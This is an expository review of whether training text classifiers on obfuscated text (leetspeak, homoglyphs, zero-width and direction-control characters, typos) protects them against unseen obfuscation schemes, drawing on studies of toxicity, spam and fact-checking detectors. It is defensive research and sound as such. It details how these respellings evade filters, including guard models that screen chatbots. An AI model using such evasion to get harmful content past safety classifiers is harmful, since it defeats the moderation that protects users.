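# Does training on obfuscated text make classifiers robust to obfuscation schemes they have not seen?

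## Obfuscated text and what counts as an unseen scheme

Text obfuscation means respelling words so that people can still read them but software no longer recognises them. Spammers use it to get messages past filters, and abusive users do the same on social media and in game chat. These filters rely on text classifiers, programs that assign each message a label such as "spam" or "harmless". Toxicity detectors are also classifiers, as are the guard models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Classifiers are trained on labelled examples, most of which have ordinary spelling, so a classifier that catches "kill" can miss "k1ll".

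The obvious fix is to add respelled examples to the training data. This usually helps against the respellings that were included, but it is harder to establish whether it helps against unseen ones, partly because researchers count different things as unseen. Here, an obfuscation scheme is one specific rule for respelling, such as a particular list of digits that stand in for letters. A family is a group of schemes that change text by the same mechanism, such as replacing letters with look-alikes.

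### What respelling does to the input

In most current classifiers, a tokeniser cuts a message such as "you are an idiot" into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than into single letters, and replaces each piece with a number. The model then works on the vectors stored under those numbers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of cutting the text. A step called pre-tokenisation first splits it at spaces, and often at digits and punctuation too. Within each chunk, the tokeniser then joins characters into pieces that were frequent in the text used to build its vocabulary, so a common word becomes one piece and a rare word becomes several.

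| Version | What a person reads | Likely pieces of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | you are an idiot | idiot |
| Leetspeak (digits or symbols of similar shape) | you are an 1d10t | 1 · d · 10 · t |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic о for Latin o) | you are an idiоt | idi · о · t |
| Zero-width character after the d | you are an idiot | id · invisible character · iot |
| Inserted space | you are an id iot | id · iot |
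| Letter swap | you are an idoit | ido · it |
| Phonetic respelling | you are an eediot | eed · iot |

The cuts around digits and spaces are more dependable than those inside a run of letters, which vary with the vocabulary and are only illustrative. *TokDrift* (2025) compares the tokenisers of 19 open-source language models and reports that most of them isolate short runs of digits, keep adjoining letters together and split off runs of symbols. Such rules split a leetspeak word before the vocabulary is applied, so "1d10t" could never become a single piece, however often it appeared. The inserted space also forces a split, because the usual algorithms do not join pieces across a pre-tokenisation boundary.

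Homoglyphs disrupt tokenisation. Latin "a" has the Unicode number U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" has U+0430, so two words that look identical on screen can be different strings. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, reports that the tokeniser then produces either an "unknown" token or the wrong subwords. Tokenisers with byte fallback, which can represent any character as raw bytes, avoid the unknown token but still produce an unusual sequence. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measures the effect on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that much of this literature uses. With 5% of characters replaced, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts escaped detection. This rose to 41% with 20% of characters replaced and stayed there at 30%. The substitutions weakened the detector considerably, but it still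 flagged most texts even with nearly 90 characters replaced in each.

Zero-width characters, such as the zero-width space U+200B, are invisible on screen but split a word when inserted into it. Some tokenisers strip them in a clean-up step, in which case inserting them has no effect.

Letter swaps and phonetic respellings use only ordinary letters, so a tokeniser splits them into familiar pieces, but not the pieces it would use for the correct spelling. Frequent misspellings are a partial exception. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which a tokeniser built on web text is more likely to hold as a single piece than one built on carefully edited text.

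Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, found that inserted symbols and look-alike characters were among the most damaging attacks on RoBERTa. They attributed this partly to unknown characters and partly to length. An altered word takes up more tokens, so a text with many of them can exceed the model's maximum input, and the end of the text is then cut off.

### Training on altered text, and scoring the result

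Character-level augmentation means adding copies of training texts with altered characters and unchanged labels. For example, the copy "You are an 1d10t" keeps the original's label, "abusive". Many papers call this adversarial training, a term that Eger and Benz note has two uses. In one, researchers compute how the model's error responds to small changes in the input and build new training examples from that gradient. In the other, they run an attack and add its output to the training data. Text studies mostly do the latter, often with a fixed set of perturbed copies made once, which is the same as augmentation.

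Scoring needs some care too. A classifier typically puts out a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a message counts as harmful. Two error rates follow:

- False-positive rate (FPR) = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts.
- False-negative rate (FNR) = harmful texts missed ÷ all harmful texts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are abusive. With an FNR of 20%, the classifier catches 40 of them. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags nine or ten of the 950 harmless messages, so about one flag in five is a mistake. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* that the rarer text-message spam is, the lower the FPR has to be.

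If training on obfuscated text simply pushes all scores upward, the classifier will miss fewer disguised insults at its old threshold, which will look like robustness. Measuring the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) guards against this because the tester sets the threshold again after training. With 10,000 harmless texts, the tester sets it so that 100 of those texts score above it, then calculates the share of harmful texts that also do.

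Two further measures of transfer are the transfer gap and the recovered share. The transfer gap is accuracy on a family when it was in training, minus accuracy on that family when it was held out. The recovered share is the fraction of the available improvement that the classifier gains without training on the family. Suppose a classifier scores 60% on homoglyphs with no augmentation, 80% after training on other families, and 95% after training on homoglyphs as well. The transfer gap is 15 points, and the recovered share is (80 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60), or about 57%. It is useful to report both because a small gap means little if the attack barely reduced accuracy.

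### Two ways of generating perturbations

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER ("visual perturber"), a tool that replaces each character in a text independently with probability p. It draws each replacement from up to 20 visual neighbours of the original character.

The chance that VIPER leaves an insult intact depends heavily on p. At p = 0.1, all five letters of "idiot" survive with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the insult often reaches the classifier unchanged. At p = 0.4, that probability is about 8%. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, ran VIPER at both settings, the lower for readability and the higher for a better chance of evasion. Eger and colleagues found that at p = 0.1 about 24% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score, and that in 55% of those cases VIPER had happened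 to alter a word on their hand-made list of 20 offensive words.

The other ingredient is the list of neighbours, and VIPER has three:

- The image-based list renders each character as a 24 × 24 picture and looks for similar pictures. It can offer a different letter altogether, such as "b" for "h".
- The description-based list uses Unicode's official names. "Latin small letter a with grave" counts as a neighbour of "a" because the name mentions the same letter in the same case.
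- The easy list holds exactly one neighbour per letter, the letter with an accent or other mark, chosen by hand.

People cope well with all of this. Six annotators restored at least 93% of characters on average, even with 80% of the text perturbed.

Eger and Benz's benchmark, Zéroe, covers a wider range of attacks. The abstract gives the number as nine, but the catalogue lists ten. The examples below apply each rule to the running message.

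| Attack | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Shuffle all letters but the first and last | ioidt |
| Full shuffle | Shuffle all letters | tdioi |
| Intruders | Insert a symbol or space between letters | i:d:i:ot |
| Disemvowelling | Delete the vowels | dt |
| Truncation | Cut the last letter | idio |
| Segmentation | Join neighbouring words | anidiot |
| Keyboard typos | Replace letters with adjacent keys | idipt |
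| Natural typos | Use human errors from Wikipedia's edit history | idoit |
| Phonetic | Respell by sound | eediot |
| Visual | Replace letters with one of 20 look-alikes | ïdıöt |

Some obfuscated text is unreadable. Few people would recognize "dt" as "idiot", and Eger and Benz included full shuffle for completeness, without assuming that people can undo it. An unreadable message is no use to an abuser, so a classifier's failures on such messages are weak evidence about its robustness.

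Zéroe also has an intensity setting called p, but here p is the share of words attacked, and the benchmark uses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Some attacks, including the intruder attack, apply p again to the characters within each chosen word. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore inserts about sixteen times as many symbols under the intruder attack, but cuts only about four times as many letters under truncation. Eger and Benz point out that two attacks at the same p are not equally strong.

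### Five degrees of novelty

Suppose a classifier's training set includes leetspeak copies made with one table (0 for o, 1 for i, 3 for e, 4 for a) and copies with one pair of adjacent letters swapped. A tester can then test the classifier on something new in at least five ways.

1. New text under a trained scheme. The test message is "what a m0r0n", which did not occur in training, but the rule that turned o into 0 did. A classifier that has learned the table by heart can pass.

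2. A new substitution table in a trained family. Now the insult reads "!d!øt". The mechanism is still look-alike substitution, with different characters. Tables in actual use disagree with one another. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxic game chat, converts 1 to i, while the attack list of Salman and colleagues has 1 standing in for l. Apply the gaming table to "ki11" and the result is "kiii". Homoglyphs vary in the same way: *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) notes that one character has several, and that popular chatbots recognise some of them and not others.

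3. A new mixture or intensity of trained schemes. "1d01t" combines a digit table with a letter swap, each familiar alone. Intensity can matter just as much. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of phishing by text message, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89 under light character obfuscation, 0.43 under medium and 0.04 under heavy.

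4. A new mechanism that still edits ordinary letters. Phonetic "eediot" and truncated "idio" belong here. No entry in a substitution table helps with them, though some general tolerance for misspelling might.

5. A new mechanism at the level of Unicode encoding or display. What is stored and what appears on screen come apart. Besides zero-width characters, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists U+202E, which makes following text run from right to left, and the backspace U+0008, which can remove a character from view while leaving it in the string.

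The order follows how far the test departs from the training rules, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. Heavy use of a trained scheme may well harm a classifier more than light use of an untrained one, and a zero-width space has no effect if the tokeniser deletes it.

The boundaries are also not always clear in practice. When Eger and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence, they perturbed the training text with VIPER's image-based list and the test text with its description-based list, and they describe the test perturbations as unseen. The second list is a new table within the same family, but they also report that the two lists share four or five of every 20 neighbours, so some of the test characters had probably appeared in training. They don't describe test perturbations from the easy list as unseen, since that list has only one replacement per letter and cannot supply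 a second table.

### Held-out rows and held-out schemes

"Held-out data" can mean held-out text or held-out obfuscation schemes. Commonly, researchers use a program to respell the whole dataset and then set some rows aside for testing. The test sentences are new, but every respelling rule used in them also appears in the training rows, so this tests only what the list above calls new text under a trained scheme. To test transfer to unseen schemes, researchers must keep an entire scheme, or preferably an entire family of schemes, out of both training and tuning.

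In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues (2023) wrote a generator, pyleetspeak, that produces leetspeak, inserts punctuation and reorders syllables. They camouflaged their texts with it before dividing them into training, validation and test sets, so the test score comes from held-out rows camouflaged by the same generator. They also tested the model on text from AugLy, an outside tool, which replaced letters with upside-down letters and emoticons. They report that the model detected these new forms accurately but struggled with altered articles and pronouns. The AugLy test bears on transfer, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the model's task was to find camouflaged words. Noticing that a character is odd probably carries over to new odd characters more easily than working out that the word underneath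 is an insult.

Eger and Benz held out schemes with a leave-one-out design, training RoBERTa on a mixture of all the attacks except the one in the test. Averaged over attacks, this improved toxic-comment classification by 9 points relative to the clean score, compared with 12 for training on the tested attack itself. On part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each word as noun, verb and so on, the figures were 4 and 16. If they had held out only rows, they would have reported the 12 and the 16. Even their design is a fairly easy test, because the mixture still includes attacks similar to the tested one. For example, a model tested on inner shuffle was trained on full shuffle.

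### Where to file homoglyphs

Holding out a family of obfuscation schemes requires deciding how to group them, and there is no natural grouping. Homoglyphs, for example, could fit in more than one family. Replacing "o" with Cyrillic "о" is like replacing it with "0", since both swap a letter for one that looks similar. But it also resembles inserting a zero-width character, since the text looks the same and only the encoding changes.

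The literature classifies them both ways, and in other ways too. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, established a group of "imperceptible" attacks, and the version of their method in TextAttack, a widely used attack library, groups homoglyphs with invisible characters, deletions and reorderings. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* counts homoglyphs as character obfuscation and altered spacing as a separate "structural" class. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), on disguising an author's style, describes a division into human-like attacks such as misspelling and non-human-like ones such as homoglyphs. Eger and Benz grouped attacks by whether training on one protects against another, and found visual substitution in the same cluster as typos, truncation and inserted symbols, though with some signs of being an outlier.

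The same tool can be classified in more than one way. Eger and colleagues present VIPER as a visual attack and remark that they could have used Cyrillic look-alikes for its easy list. Rusert and colleagues describe it as exploiting characters outside the standard Unicode range, which systems rarely train on. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether two schemes differ also depends on the tokeniser. Some tokenisers strip accents, which turns "ï" back into "i" but leaves Cyrillic "о" unchanged, so a classifier behind such a tokeniser receives quite different inputs from two look-alike schemes that a person would group together.

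Other areas of security have the same problem. Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in text that a language model processes. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found that existing taxonomies of prompt injection classify attacks by incompatible criteria, and that actual attacks usually combine several techniques.

How obfuscation schemes are grouped can change what a result shows about generalisation. Suppose a classifier trained on leetspeak fails on homoglyphs. If both count as look-alike substitution, the classifier has failed to generalise even within a family. If homoglyphs count as an encoding trick, the same failure shows only that robustness does not extend beyond the family, which is a much milder finding. This problem affects a result from Salman and colleagues. They trained on invisible characters, which their table of attacks groups with homoglyphs. But they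 treated homoglyphs as a separate class when concluding that robustness carries over within classes but not reliably between them. Under the table's grouping, the poor homoglyph score would have counted as a failure within a class.

No grouping is correct for every purpose, so it makes sense to choose one before testing, explain the choice, and publish the score for each scheme as well as the family averages. A reader can then move homoglyphs to the other group and check whether the conclusion holds.

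## What a classifier can learn from perturbed training text

A classifier can improve on the respellings it was trained on in at least four ways. It can memorise particular altered spellings, rely on the words left intact, treat odd characters as a sign of abuse, or recover the underlying letters. Only the last amounts to reading the disguised word. Real classifiers probably combine these methods, and the combination determines how well they handle an unseen scheme.

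Suppose the training set contains the abusive message "what a pathetic idiot". Augmentation applies the same leetspeak table as before (0, 1, 3 and 4 for o, i, e and a) to one word at a time, producing copies such as "what a pathetic 1d10t" and "what a p4th3t1c idiot".

### Four routes to the same gain

The simplest thing a classifier can learn from perturbed text is the altered spellings themselves. It can reduce its training error by associating the pieces of "1d10t" (1 · d · 10 · t) with the label "abusive", without learning to treat the 1 as an i. In *All You Need is "Love"*, a study of attacks on hate-speech detectors, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) say they augmented the training data to put altered forms of each word into the model's vocabulary. They expected this to work better against leetspeak, where their rule gives each word one altered form, than against typos, where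 they swapped two inner letters at random ("pathetic" has 15 pairs to choose from). One of their neural detectors, trained on racist and sexist tweets, had an F1 score of 0.76 on unaltered hate speech. Leetspeak reduced this to 0.09 and typos to 0.27, and augmentation raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.67 respectively. Memorising spellings would explain why augmentation worked better against leetspeak, but so would learning to recover the original letters, since a fixed substitution rule is easier to learn than how to undo random swaps.

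Memorisation stops working when a scheme allows many spellings of a word. A tool like VIPER, with 20 look-alikes for each letter, can write "idiot" in 21⁵ ways, or about 4.1 million. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, a study of Facebook posts that beg for likes, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) say that training on perturbed text fails to protect a classifier because of this combinatorial explosion.

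A classifier learns to rely on intact words in a different way. In "what a pathetic 1d10t", the word that would usually indicate the label is disguised but the label hasn't changed, so training gives more weight to "pathetic". Eger and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit of adversarial training came from this effect. They compared it to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. If they were right, training with random character replacements should help about as much as training with look-alikes. Random replacement did generally help, though less, so some of the gain required no information about which characters look alike.

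Their results on converting written words to their pronunciation support the same conclusion. Every letter matters in this task, so a model has little else to rely on when it can't recognize one. Adversarial training did not help against look-alikes from the description-based list, most of which were new to the model, but it did help against those from the easy list, which may have occurred in training.

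A classifier can learn to treat odd characters as a sign of abuse if the developer adds altered copies of only the abusive texts. If 50 of 1,000 messages are abusive and the developer alters copies of just those 50, every odd-looking text in the training set is abusive, and flagging anything odd classifies all 50 correctly. If the developer alters copies of all 1,000, 5% of the odd-looking texts are abusive, the same share as among the originals, so odd characters don't help predict abuse.

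Classifiers do pick up cues like this. Among the detectors Gröndahl and colleagues tested, one seemed unusually good at telling merely offensive tweets from hateful ones. It classed 89% of the offensive tweets as non-hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for the other detectors. This was because its vocabulary was small. On average, over 40% of the words in each of these tweets were unknown to it, and it had learned to associate the "unknown" token with harmless text, which favoured the abuser.

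Developers hope the classifier will learn to recover the original letters. The perturbed copies include "1d10t", "p4th3t1c" and many other words in which 1 replaces i, and a single rule covers them all. The more distinct words the copies contain, the more memorised entries that rule can replace. The tokeniser makes the rule harder to learn because it treats the first 1 in "1d10t" as a separate token but makes the second part of the token "10". The model therefore has to learn the same substitution several times.

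### What each route predicts

The table shows the effect of augmentation compared with training the same classifier without it. The entries for each route apply when no other route is at work and "moron" appeared in training only in its plain spelling.

| Test | Memorised spellings | Intact words | Oddness as a cue | Letter recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained word, new table: "what a pathetic !d!øt" | No gain | Gain | Gain | Gain only if the model can identify the new characters |
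| Word never obfuscated in training: "what a pathetic m0r0n" | No gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Every informative word altered: "what a p4th3t1c 1d10t" | Gain | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Obfuscated harmless text: "what a f4nt4st1c 1d34" | Few extra false alarms | Few extra false alarms | Many false alarms | Few extra false alarms |
| New family: "what a pathetic eediot" | No gain | Gain | Gain only if the new family also looks odd | No gain unless the skill goes beyond the trained table |

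If a classifier has only memorised "1d10t" from obfuscated training text, that training doesn't help it recognise "m0r0n". But a classifier could correctly flag "what a pathetic m0r0n" in three other ways. It could rely on the intact word "pathetic", detect the odd characters, or use a learned rule that 0 stands for o to recover "moron", a word it learned from plain text. Flagging this message alone is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can decode obfuscated words.

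Running the tests separately isn't enough either, because a classifier that combines memorised spellings with reliance on intact words can flag both "what a pathetic m0r0n" and "what a p4th3t1c 1d10t" without recovering any of the altered letters. To block both shortcuts, a tester needs a message like "what a w0rthl3ss m0r0n", where every informative word is altered and neither was obfuscated in training. A harmless message with similar alterations, such as "what a w0nd3rful m0rn1ng", checks whether the classifier is just flagging odd spelling. A classifier that consistently flags the insults and not the harmless messages has very probably learned the substitutions, but this result covers only the substitutions used in training.

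Ordinary evaluations on held-out rows do close to the opposite. They use the same table as in training and most of the same words. Many informative words survive at moderate intensity, and often only the harmful texts are altered. All four routes raise the score under these conditions, so a result of 95% doesn't show which one produced it.

Gröndahl and colleagues altered only the hateful texts in their test sets. After training on augmented data, the small-vocabulary detector scored 0.76 on leetspeak, while the version trained without augmentation had scored 0.69 on plain text. Learning to recover the original letters should only bring the score back to its plain-text level, so something else probably contributed. The detector may have treated odd-looking text as a sign of hate, although the augmentation covered both classes, or it may simply have benefited from twice as much training data,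 and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

In text correction, a system can score well on synthetic errors and poorly on real ones. In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) describe a rule-based corrector for scanned documents in which the scanning software had confused Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes. The same corrector, unchanged between tests, restored 99.3% of the homoglyphs in a synthetic test set but only 7.2% of those in real scans.

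### The argument from missing information

According to the table, letter recovery extends to a new set of character substitutions only if the model can identify the new characters. There is a simple argument that it often can't identify them.

If "ï" and "ø" never occur in training, their input vectors start with random values and are never adjusted, except by weight decay, which shrinks all values. Training changes an input vector in other ways only when its character appears, and it never gives the classifier any information about the character's shape.

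If neither "ï" nor "ø" appears in the training data and both start with random vectors, swapping their vectors leaves the training data unchanged. Averaged over random starts, the model must therefore treat "hït" and "høt" identically, although a person reads them as "hit" and "hot". *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) uses a symmetry of this kind to prove that fully connected networks, the simplest type of neural network, fail on tasks with unseen symbols however much training data they get.

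Some systems lose even more information. The character-level classifier that Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020) attacked in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* gives every character outside its vocabulary the same all-zero vector, so "hït" and "høt" are identical inputs.

Something similar can happen to characters that do have vectors of their own. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, studied what training does to the output vectors of tokens that never appear. They prove that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

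1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r a limit on the size of the model's internal features, and p the highest probability the model gives to either token on the training data. Once the model fits the data well, p is close to zero and the factor drops below 1. With ηλ = 0.0001 and p negligible, the distance would fall below 1% of its starting value within 50,000 steps.

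Many language models use one table for both input and output vectors, so the input vectors collapse too. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 reserved tokens that were never used in training. Lazić and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of these tokens' vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the smallest model it averaged 0.78, against 0.09 for ordinary tokens. The effect was much weaker in the largest model, at 0.24 against 0.01. The argument doesn't depend on this collapse, because the vectors of unseen characters carry no information about the characters' shapes even when they are clearly distinct.

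Training on text teaches a model little about what characters look like, even when those characters occur in the training text. Eger and colleagues trained a character-based language model covering 30,000 Unicode characters on a corpus of a billion words, then looked up the nearest neighbours of letters such as "e" and "A". Apart from a few very common cases, the neighbours didn't look like the originals, and most were Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters that appeared more or less at random. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) reports that near-identical pairs such as 戊 and 戌 had a cosine similarity of 0.008 in a model that receives characters as index numbers, compared with 0.26 in one that receives pictures of the characters.

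As one would expect, classifiers perform worse on obfuscation they were not trained on. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) studied systems that search recorded speech for a typed keyword. It tested a model based on character identities with homoglyphs from outside its training data, and the model's scores fell by about 31 and 25 points on two test sets. The spam classifier that Salman and colleagues trained on inserted characters scored 19.8 points lower on homoglyphs than a fully trained one.

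This argument applies only to substitutions, where the original letter is gone. A letter swap or an inserted space keeps all the original letters, so a model could in principle learn to reassemble them. The argument also doesn't rule out a model using relations between unknown characters. In "!d!øt", for example, the same character fills the first and third places, which narrows down the possible words, as in a cryptogram. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to tell "same" from "different" from examples like AA and AB, then apply this to symbols they have never seen. The proof assumes a very wide one-layer model and large amounts of varied data, so it shows only that this is possible, and a spam filter may not do it.

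### Where the information could come from instead

The characters in an unseen scheme may already be familiar to the classifier. Most classifiers start from a language model pretrained on huge amounts of web text, which includes plenty of leetspeak and accented letters. If "1d10t" appears in the same sort of sentences as "idiot", the model can learn the connection from usage, without access to the characters' shapes.

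There is decent evidence that models pick up spelling indirectly. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) trained a probe, a small separate model, to spell out tokens from their vectors alone, and found a surprising amount of character information in several pretrained models. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) found the same for Cyrillic and other alphabets, with larger models generally doing better. They attribute part of this information to the tokeniser splitting related strings in different ways, as also happens with obfuscated text. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), however, a linear probe could not extract any character information from token vectors.

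But knowing which letters a token contains is different from knowing which characters look alike. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that describes the letter H correctly but fails to work out what it looks like folded along its horizontal axis.

Direct tests on homoglyphs (look-alike characters) suggest that pretraining covers some of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, restored 52.4% of the homoglyphs in the real Uzbek scans of Ochilov and colleagues, but it also introduced 1,132 new errors, many of them in codes and abbreviations that had been correct. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* reports homoglyphs that popular chatbots miss, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily. The reply therefore narrows the argument without refuting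 it, because a scheme counts as unseen only if it was also absent from pretraining, which testers can seldom check.

Context can also identify a word. The grammar of "I will h?t you" points to "hit" whatever the middle character looks like, but grammar helps much less in "that was a real h?t". Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary entries that are one edit away from "like", so a classifier may have to rely heavily on context to identify an altered word.

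Eger and colleagues tested how well context compensates for perturbed characters, using the version of their language model without visual information. They checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to the vector of its own perturbed copy than to that of a random other sentence. With 10% of characters perturbed using the description-based list, it was closer in 98% of cases. This fell to 38% with 40% of characters perturbed, and to 1% with all of them perturbed. Context works while most of the text is intact, which makes using it hard to distinguish from relying on intact words. Both fail when every informative word is altered.

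A model that works on raw bytes has no unknown characters, and related characters may share some bytes, but this sharing follows the layout of Unicode and has little to do with shape. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, Latin "i" is the byte 69 and "ï" is C3 AF, so they share no bytes, while "ï" shares C3 with "ø" (C3 B8). Cyrillic "о" (D0 BE) and Latin "o" (6F) look alike but also share no bytes. If an accent is stored as a separate character after the letter, however, the letter keeps its original byte.

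Byte-level models cope well with ordinary misspellings, which leave most bytes in place. Altıntaş and colleagues report a drop of just 0.04 for one such model on English spelling errors. Results on unseen noise are less encouraging. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a widely used byte-level model and found it more robust overall than its subword counterpart, but some unseen noise, such as text in spaced-out capitals, was highly detrimental. *MANTa* (2022) compared models under random byte edits. ByT5 and the subword model T5 did about equally well when the edits appeared only at test time, but ByT5 did better when the training data also contained them.

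Ochilov and colleagues ran what is probably the cleanest comparison, training the same byte-level model twice on the same text and changing only the noise. The model removed 15.1% of the character errors in real scans when trained on homoglyph errors, but increased errors by 7.1% when trained on random visual noise. Both runs used the same byte encoding, which lacks information about homoglyphs, so that information had to come from the training noise.

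## Choosing which perturbations to train on

A developer who adds respelled text to a training set must choose which families of respelling to include, how many to include, how much of each text to alter, whether to make the altered copies once or afresh in every epoch (one pass through the training data), and whether to alter both classes. Much of the evidence comes from machine translation and image recognition, and many of the studies tested only on schemes that were also in training. The evidence is therefore more useful for covering known schemes than for preparing for unknown ones.

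### Which families to include

A translation experiment shows most clearly which perturbations protect against which others. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained models to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. They replaced all the source text in the training set with a noisy version, then tested each model on every kind of noise. Four kinds were artificial: swapping two adjacent inner letters, shuffling the inner letters, shuffling all the letters, and replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The fifth was real misspellings, which for French came from Wikipedia's edit history and covered about 40% of the words.

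The table gives the French results for a model that builds each word from its characters. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Clean text | Adjacent swap | Inner shuffle | Full shuffle | Keyboard typo | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Adjacent swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
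| Inner shuffle | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full shuffle | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Full shuffle + keyboard typo | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Full shuffle + keyboard typo + real errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full shuffles also protected against milder scrambling, with a recovered share of 90% on adjacent swaps, but training on swaps recovered only 3% on full shuffles. This makes sense because a model trained on swaps can still use the first and last letters, while one trained on full shuffles cannot use letter order at all. Belinkov and Bisk found that the weights of the model trained on full shuffles were close to uniform, so it was roughly averaging the letters of each word.

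But the same training reduced performance on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1. A model that ignores letter order must rely mostly on which letters are present, and a typo changes those letters. None of the artificial noise helped much with real errors either. The best mixture, full shuffles plus keyboard typos, recovered 7%.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a much better result with the same talks and the same sources of real errors. They left 60% of the training words clean and gave each word a 10% chance of each of four edits: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one at random, or swapping two neighbours. On German text with as many real errors as their list allowed (39% of words), this training raised the score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss the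 errors had caused. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

They then varied the mixture for German:

| Edit | Change when it is the only edit | Change when it is removed from the full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +4.9 | −8.4 |
| Insertion | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| Random replacement | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Swap | +1.6 | −0.3 |

The two studies' findings are fairly consistent. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors and found that 32% were missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", and 34% were phonetic. None of their artificial edits changes the length of a word. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the model to tolerate letters in unexpected places. Their training mixture also included deletions, one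 of the main mechanisms behind the real errors, so the test was closer to a new mixture of trained schemes than to a new family of schemes.

Missing mechanisms probably aren't the whole explanation. Training on swaps alone gained 1.6 points for Karpukhin and colleagues but lost 0.6 on real German errors for Belinkov and Bisk. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word of four or more letters and made their noisy text only once, so lighter or more varied noise may have helped Karpukhin and colleagues. The models also differed, so I wouldn't read much into a gap of two points.

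A training set for a toxicity classifier has a similar gap if it is built only from substitution tables. Leetspeak and homoglyphs mostly replace one character with another, so the classifier would never see a word with a letter missing or a full stop in the middle. Testing perturbation families one at a time can also mislead. In the German table, random replacement was slightly harmful on its own, but removing it from the mixture lowered performance by three points.

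Some families of perturbations are useless to train on because of how the classifier splits up text. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained seven hate-speech detectors on one attack at a time and tested each on that same attack. When they removed all the spaces, the five word-based detectors had F1 scores of 0.00 or 0.01, and retraining raised none of them above 0.02. These detectors treat a comment without spaces as a single unknown word, so training on it helps only if exactly the same comment appears again. Retraining raised the two character-based detectors from about 0.55 to 0.75, their original level. Subword tokenisers fall in between, since they may or may not split "youareanidiot" into pieces that include "idiot".

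Classifier results also support choosing perturbation families by mechanism. Salman and colleagues trained a spam filter only on inserted characters. It came within 2.3 points of a fully trained filter on five other attacks of the same class, and within 4.0 points on a reordering attack. It lagged much further behind on homoglyphs, which needed their own training examples. This filter would probably have gained much more from a first homoglyph table than from a sixth kind of insertion.

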